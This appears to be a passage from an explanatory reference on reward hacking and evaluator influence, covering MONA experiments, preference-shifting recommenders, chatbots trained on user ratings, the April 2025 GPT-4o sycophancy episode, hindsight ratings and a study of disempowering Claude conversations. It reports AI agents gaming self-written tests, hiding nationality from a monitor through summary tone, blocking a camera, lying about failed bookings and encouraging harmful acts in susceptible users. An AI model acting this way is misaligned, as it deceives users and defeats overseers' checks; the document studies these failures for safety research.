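In their first experiment, an agent shapes the standard it is later judged by. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score was mainly the share of the agent's own tests that the code passed.

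Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model earned a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA agent had the same reward function, but training didn't credit its tests for the success of the later code. It earned a lower measured reward and wrote better programs. The results held across ten training runs of each method. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it.

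The second experiment involved concealment. The model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it. The model then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the balance of income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time.

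The ordinary agent scored higher than an agent could without knowing the applicant's nationality, though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agent had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones, and to use that difference at the second step. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's decisions changed but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without that information.

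The monitor mattered little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone of the summary. They suggest the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. MONA's advantage in this task therefore came mostly from cutting the link between the two steps, and little from the evaluator's foresight.

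The third experiment used a small grid world where an agent was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in, so the agent can score twice by first using one of the blocks to obstruct the camera's view. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single block as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to obstruct the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with large errors they could still find a horizon at which it did so without cheating.

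These three experiments show that the mechanism works in settings designed to contain a trick that increases reward. The two with language models have only two steps, and no human evaluator changes their mind in any of the three. Farquhar and colleagues also report an inconclusive fourth experiment, in which two agents could have colluded in a series of auctions. Under ordinary training, the agents explored collusion but didn't settle on it, so there was no sustained collusion for MONA to prevent.

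### When the approval depends on outcomes

The two-video recommender and a MONA agent both choose the option with the highest score for the present plus the future. The recommender estimates the future part from the observed results of its own choices, whereas the MONA agent gets it from what an evaluator expects and approves of. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if the evaluator updated each approval to match the rewards that followed, the MONA agent would become an ordinary long-horizon agent.

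In an intermediate version of the loan task, approval of a summary depended on the result when a fixed copy of the model used it to make the loan decision. The agent being trained could no longer coordinate with its future self, because the copy never learned. But the agent soon discovered that the copy responded to a summary's tone, and it began hiding the nationality there. Basing approval on another model's outcomes was enough to bring back the behaviour that MONA had removed.

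Accurate prediction can cause the same problem without any feedback from outcomes. Suppose an evaluator correctly foresees that a conspiracy video will lead to 20 more minutes of viewing, and approves of anything that increases viewing. The video's total is then 4 + 20 = 24, compared with 20 for news, and the MONA agent convinces users just as the retrained recommender did. Farquhar and colleagues prove the general result that if the approval equals the future reward under the best long-horizon policy, MONA learns that policy too. They present this as a benefit for capability, but it also means that the protection depends on the evaluator judging whether a plan is good instead of predicting how well it will score.

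Farquhar and colleagues give a similar warning about prediction markets. Traders might notice a nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict a high score and bid up the approval, while the evaluator remains unaware of the trick. Designers must take more care in choosing what to have traders forecast when the traders are more skilled.

### What MONA gives up and what it leaves

An agent that learns only plans its evaluator recognizes as good will miss good plans that the evaluator doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in one game looked like a mistake to leading players but later proved brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, because no human evaluator would have approved it in advance. Such an agent can still outperform its evaluator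 in one respect. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would complete the task from each point, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best available step every time.

Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people could no longer check. They also rejected showing evaluators a simulation of an action's consequences, which other researchers had suggested as a remedy for sycophancy. They argued that judging by outcomes, even simulated ones, can reward multi-step tricks.

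MONA does not prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply can win approval within a single step. Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval of its current step, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it could do so by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The agent might even have more to gain from misleading the rater than under a plain one-step reward, because it can now also win approval by giving a false impression of what will happen later.

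The longer a step is, the more an agent can influence its evaluator within it. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than the evaluator can judge accurately, and too short for the agent to do serious harm. For a chat assistant, a single reply meets these requirements better than a whole conversation. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, one conversation shifted people's beliefs, so an agent that received one approval per conversation could change the evaluator's beliefs considerably before being judged.

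Designers can also extend the horizon a little, so that the agent counts the rewards of the next few steps and relies on approval for the rest. Farquhar and colleagues warn that rewards beyond the horizon can then still affect the agent's choices indirectly. For example, an agent that counts two steps considers what it will do at the second, and it has been trained to choose that action partly for the reward at the third. The researchers expect this indirect effect to be less dangerous than optimizing for later rewards directly.

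One-step training also doesn't remove long-term aims that a model has acquired elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model trained to predict only the next word can still write a coherent paragraph, and that a "character" instilled by other training might pursue strategies over many steps. A developer could also reintroduce selection for long-term reward. If a company trained ten MONA agents and released the one that had collected the most approval after a month with the same evaluators, it would favour an agent that had happened to make those evaluators easier to please.

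## Experiments that changed the horizon or the time of the rating

The theorems about influence describe agents that have already found the best policy. Real training may never find it, so experiments are needed to show whether a trained agent acts on an incentive to influence its evaluator. Evans and Kasirzadeh's recommender did, but they trained it with a single discount factor, so their simulation doesn't show what a different horizon would have changed. (Worked figures in this section without a named source are this reference's own arithmetic.)

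### Two horizons, the same simulated users

In their 2022 experiments on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic recommender (γ = 0) and a long-horizon one (γ = 0.99) with the same algorithm on the same simulated users. Both received a reward for engagement at each step, so the horizon varied while the delay d stayed at zero.

Each user's preference and each item of content is a direction on a circle. An item scores 1 if it points the same way as the preference and −1 if it points the opposite way. Users start at around 130 degrees and shift towards content they expect to see more of. Those near 270 degrees choose most consistently, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. With random recommendations, users tend to drift towards 80 degrees.

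The long-horizon recommender pushed users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. To measure the shift, Carroll and colleagues compare how well the chosen items suit the user's present preferences with how well the same items would have suited the original ones. A large gap means the items suit the user mostly because the recommender has changed the user's preferences.

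| Recommender | Score by present preferences | Score by original preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 3.72 |
| Long-horizon, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | 7.57 |
| Myopic, with penalty for shifts | 6.20 | 3.61 | 2.59 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | −0.93 |

When engagement was the only reward, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31% and doubled the gap. The myopic recommender gained nothing from later preferences, so the shift it caused was a side effect.

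The penalty, which scores items by the three versions of the user described earlier, reverses the effect of the horizon. The myopic recommender picks items that suit all three versions now, but it ignores how those items will change the user. The long-horizon recommender accounts for that change and avoids it. A longer horizon therefore made the recommender better at pursuing its objective, which increased the shift without the penalty and reduced it with the penalty.

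Carroll and colleagues also used their neural network to estimate these scores from users' choices. It correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it underestimated the shift that the unpenalised long-horizon recommender had caused, putting the gap at 4.3 instead of 7.6. A company could use such a network to choose between two recommenders, but relying on it to decide whether the shift was small enough to accept would be risky.

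The experiment compares only two discount factors, so it would miss an incentive that appears only at horizons in between. Because the researchers chose users whom a recommender could manipulate, the doubling doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real site.

### Training a chatbot on users' ratings

A longer horizon doesn't always produce more influence, because training may not teach the agent to exploit it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In exploratory runs with horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase compared with horizons of one or two steps. They concluded that their multi-step training method was too weak, so the result is poor evidence that long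 horizons are safe.

Short horizons were enough to cause serious harm. In the main experiments, the chatbot replied only once or twice per conversation, and another language model played the users. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model, along with their ratings, and trained it to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

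Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned a different strategy for each setting:

- In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed with even their most extreme views.

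In the first version of the therapy setting, every simulated user rewarded encouragement. Because this is unrealistic, Williams and colleagues reduced the share of such users to 2%. The chatbot still learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

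Encouraging only susceptible users can raise a chatbot's average rating even when encouraging everyone would lower it. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by one point and lowers anyone else's by one point. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 0.96 points, while encouraging only the susceptible users raises it by 0.02. A developer who watched the average rating would hardly notice the second change.

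Standard tests did not detect it either. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

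That substitution matters for the choice of delay. A late rating could penalise a false confirmation, because a user who believes it will probably discover the truth by the day of the flight. But a user who has given up the trip may never learn that the booking tool failed, so even a late rating could be favourable.

All the users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers' instructions made some of them reward harmful replies. The experiments therefore show how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how often real people give them.

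### Immediate ratings in ChatGPT

Five months later, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update of April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users, with positive results. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it. The release was completed on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from its monitoring, which included user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore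 the previous version on Monday.

This update was not an experiment on horizon or delay. It also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thinks several changes may have combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI says user ratings "likely" amplified the problem, but its account doesn't show how the model would have behaved with the other changes and without those ratings.

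The episode also doesn't show that people changed their minds over the weekend. The early testers were a small group, while the later feedback came from all of ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone rated the model twice. The episode shows that approval in a short test can lead a company to release a model that it withdraws days later. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not say how long it would wait before measuring it or what users would learn in the meantime.

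### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a later rating in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). They trained some chatbots on ratings that users gave right after a conversation and others on ratings that users gave after seeing a simulated outcome of their decision.

Their argument starts from how a user judges advice before knowing its result. The user has to estimate how useful the decision will be, and that estimate depends on beliefs that the chatbot has just influenced. In simplified form:

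- an immediate rating reflects E[U(s)], where s follows the user's beliefs after the conversation;
- a hindsight rating reflects E[U(s)], where s follows a separate model of the world.

Here, s is the true state, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and U is how useful the user's decision turns out to be.

Suppose a user needs an 8K television, and buying a set is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. None of the available sets has 8K. An honest chatbot says so, and the user buys nothing, which is worth 0. A dishonest chatbot makes the user 90% sure that a set has 8K, so buying it seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and an immediate rating favours the lie. If a rough simulator gives the set a 20% chance of having 8K, a hindsight rating favours honesty, because the purchase is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average.

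Even an inaccurate simulator won't reward the lie if the lie can't affect the simulator's errors. Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation out of the simulator's input to ensure this. This precaution matters because in one MONA experiment, an agent learned to sway a fixed copy of its own model through the tone of a summary.

#### Training with simulated users

Liang and colleagues trained two of Meta's models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the users and the outcomes. In each case, the chatbot could see the features of three options, while the user had to ask about them. For training, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for each kind of advice.

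The researchers scored each decision separately from the user's satisfaction. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option that failed the user's requirement scored −1. An option that met the requirement scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, a user who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable set cost $400 would score 0.8.

With immediate ratings, users became more satisfied during training, but their decisions got worse. For Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, the average decision ended up worse than buying nothing, because the chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. With hindsight ratings, users' satisfaction and decisions both improved.

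#### The same person, before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for the shopping task. Each person received a requirement for a product and questioned one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. They decided whether to buy a product and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep the product or return it.

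| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The less honest chatbot scored 0.05 points higher than the other in ratings given before the outcome, and 1.06 points lower in ratings given afterwards. A developer choosing the higher-rated chatbot would pick a different one depending on when the ratings were collected, although the first difference is too small to mean much. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating had no detectable correlation with the quality of their decision.

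This experiment changed the time of the rating, but the chatbot had no contact with people between their decision and the second rating, so it could not explain away a disappointing purchase. The results support rating in hindsight when the evaluator receives reliable evidence and the agent stays silent. They do not show what would happen if the chatbot kept talking to its users while they waited.

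The study also changed what people knew much more than how long they waited. The second rating came within the same task, so any goodwill or distrust the chatbot had created had little time to fade. A rating a month later would combine the effects of evidence and time.

### Outcomes that arrive too late or never appear

The value of hindsight depends on which outcome people see. In Liang and colleagues' human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot wrongly persuaded someone that no product was suitable, the second rating would not reflect the mistake. The chatbot that talked users out of booking exploited a similar gap in a different safeguard. A designer could close the gap in hindsight ratings by also telling people what would have happened if they had chosen differently. This is easy in a simulated shop but hard for career advice.

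A late rating can also come before the harm. In Williams and colleagues' experiment on harmful choices, the user could act on the chatbot's first reply before the conversation continued. The simulation made the act enjoyable, which could raise the user's ratings of the chatbot's later replies. This gave the chatbot an incentive to encourage the act.

The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but some real choices follow the same pattern. Someone who takes advice to smoke and has just enjoyed a first cigarette knows one result of the advice, but not the harm to their health, which matters most. A rating given a week later might be no better, and one given thirty years later would come too late to be useful for training.

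### Approval and regret in Claude conversations

Real conversations contain signs of both early approval and later regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead users to believe something false, adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of their own, or let it make decisions that should reflect their values. Other language models classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them.

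One part of the study covered more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Users seemed to like being agreed with or told what to do.

In conversations where the harm appeared to have happened, users' ratings were still above average if they had adopted false beliefs, but well below average if they had acted against their own values or accepted judgements that were not their own.

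A separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 helps explain the difference. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent Claude-drafted messages to partners, relatives or people they were dating. Many soon regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, users had come to believe in conspiracies or secret surveillance. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still held those beliefs.

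The people who sent the messages got evidence that Claude did not control, because the recipients replied angrily or blocked them. The people who believed in conspiracies tended to treat new events as further proof. Waiting before asking for a rating would probably help in the first group, but it could leave the second group's ratings as high as before, much as it does with Bob.

However, the comparison is partly circular. The classifiers often recognised that an action had gone wrong because the user complained, and users who complain are likely to give a thumbs-down. They recognised false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which are likely to come with a thumbs-up. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so the study has no separate ratings from before and after a user's regret.

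Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they could not identify users who regretted a message but never mentioned it to Claude, or mentioned it only in a new conversation. They found signs of misguided action in 0.018% of the December conversations and of false belief in 0.048%, and they regard both figures as likely lower bounds.

The study offers a little evidence about repeated contact. In most groups of conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, the risk grew as the conversation went on, with users building on each confirmation. When users asked for moral verdicts, the risk usually stayed level. This doesn't establish that additional exchanges increased the risk, because users decided how long to continue, and someone with a growing delusion may write more.

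Favourable ratings do not always pass directly into training either. Developers often train a preference model, which predicts the replies that people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 replies to each and kept the reply that the preference model scored highest. This selection did not change the share of disempowering replies much, so the preference model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for such replies nor counteracted it.

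### How to separate delay from contact

None of these studies varied the delay and the number of intervening interactions separately, though other studies may have. Liang and colleagues changed when people gave their rating but allowed no contact in between. Williams and colleagues allowed a second exchange but did not test different delays.

An experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning people to one of two assistants. Both would give the same advice, but one would also flatter the user and praise its own suggestions. Half of the people with each assistant would rate the advice after 7 days and half after 28. In each of the resulting four groups, half would have no further contact with the assistant and half would have six more conversations with it.

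| | No follow-up (n = 0) | Six follow-ups (n = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on day 7 | Advice on day 0 only | Further conversations on days 1 to 6 |
| Rating on day 28 | Advice on day 0 only | Further conversations on days 22 to 27 |

In both rows, the follow-ups would take place during the six days before the rating, so their influence would have the same time to fade. The difference between the two assistants' average ratings in each of the four conditions would show how much the flattery had raised the ratings. People who talk to any assistant more often may come to like it more, but this would affect both assistants and largely cancel out.

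The researchers would also have to control what people learned about the outcome. They could withhold it until everyone had given a rating, then reveal it and ask again, as Liang and colleagues did. The first rating would measure the effects of time and contact, and comparing it with the second would show how much learning the outcome changed people's ratings. Asking people to rate an answer from an unfamiliar assistant would help distinguish a change in their standards from fondness for the assistant they had been using.

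Such an experiment would need many participants. Ratings in Liang and colleagues' study had standard deviations of roughly 0.9 to 1.6 points. If the standard deviation were 1.3, the experiment would need about 2,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that the longer delay changed the gain from flattery by 0.3 points. It would need about 9,400 to have the same chance of detecting that this change was 0.3 points larger with follow-ups than without them.

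These ratings would show how much an agent could gain from influence, but not whether training would teach it to seek that gain. To test that, researchers could use the results to build simulated users and then train otherwise identical agents under each of the four conditions. In one version, the agent being trained would conduct the follow-ups, and training would adjust its behavior in all its conversations to raise the final rating. In another, an assistant that isn't being trained would conduct them. If extra conversations increased manipulation only in the first version, the likely cause would be the agent's control over those conversations rather than their number.
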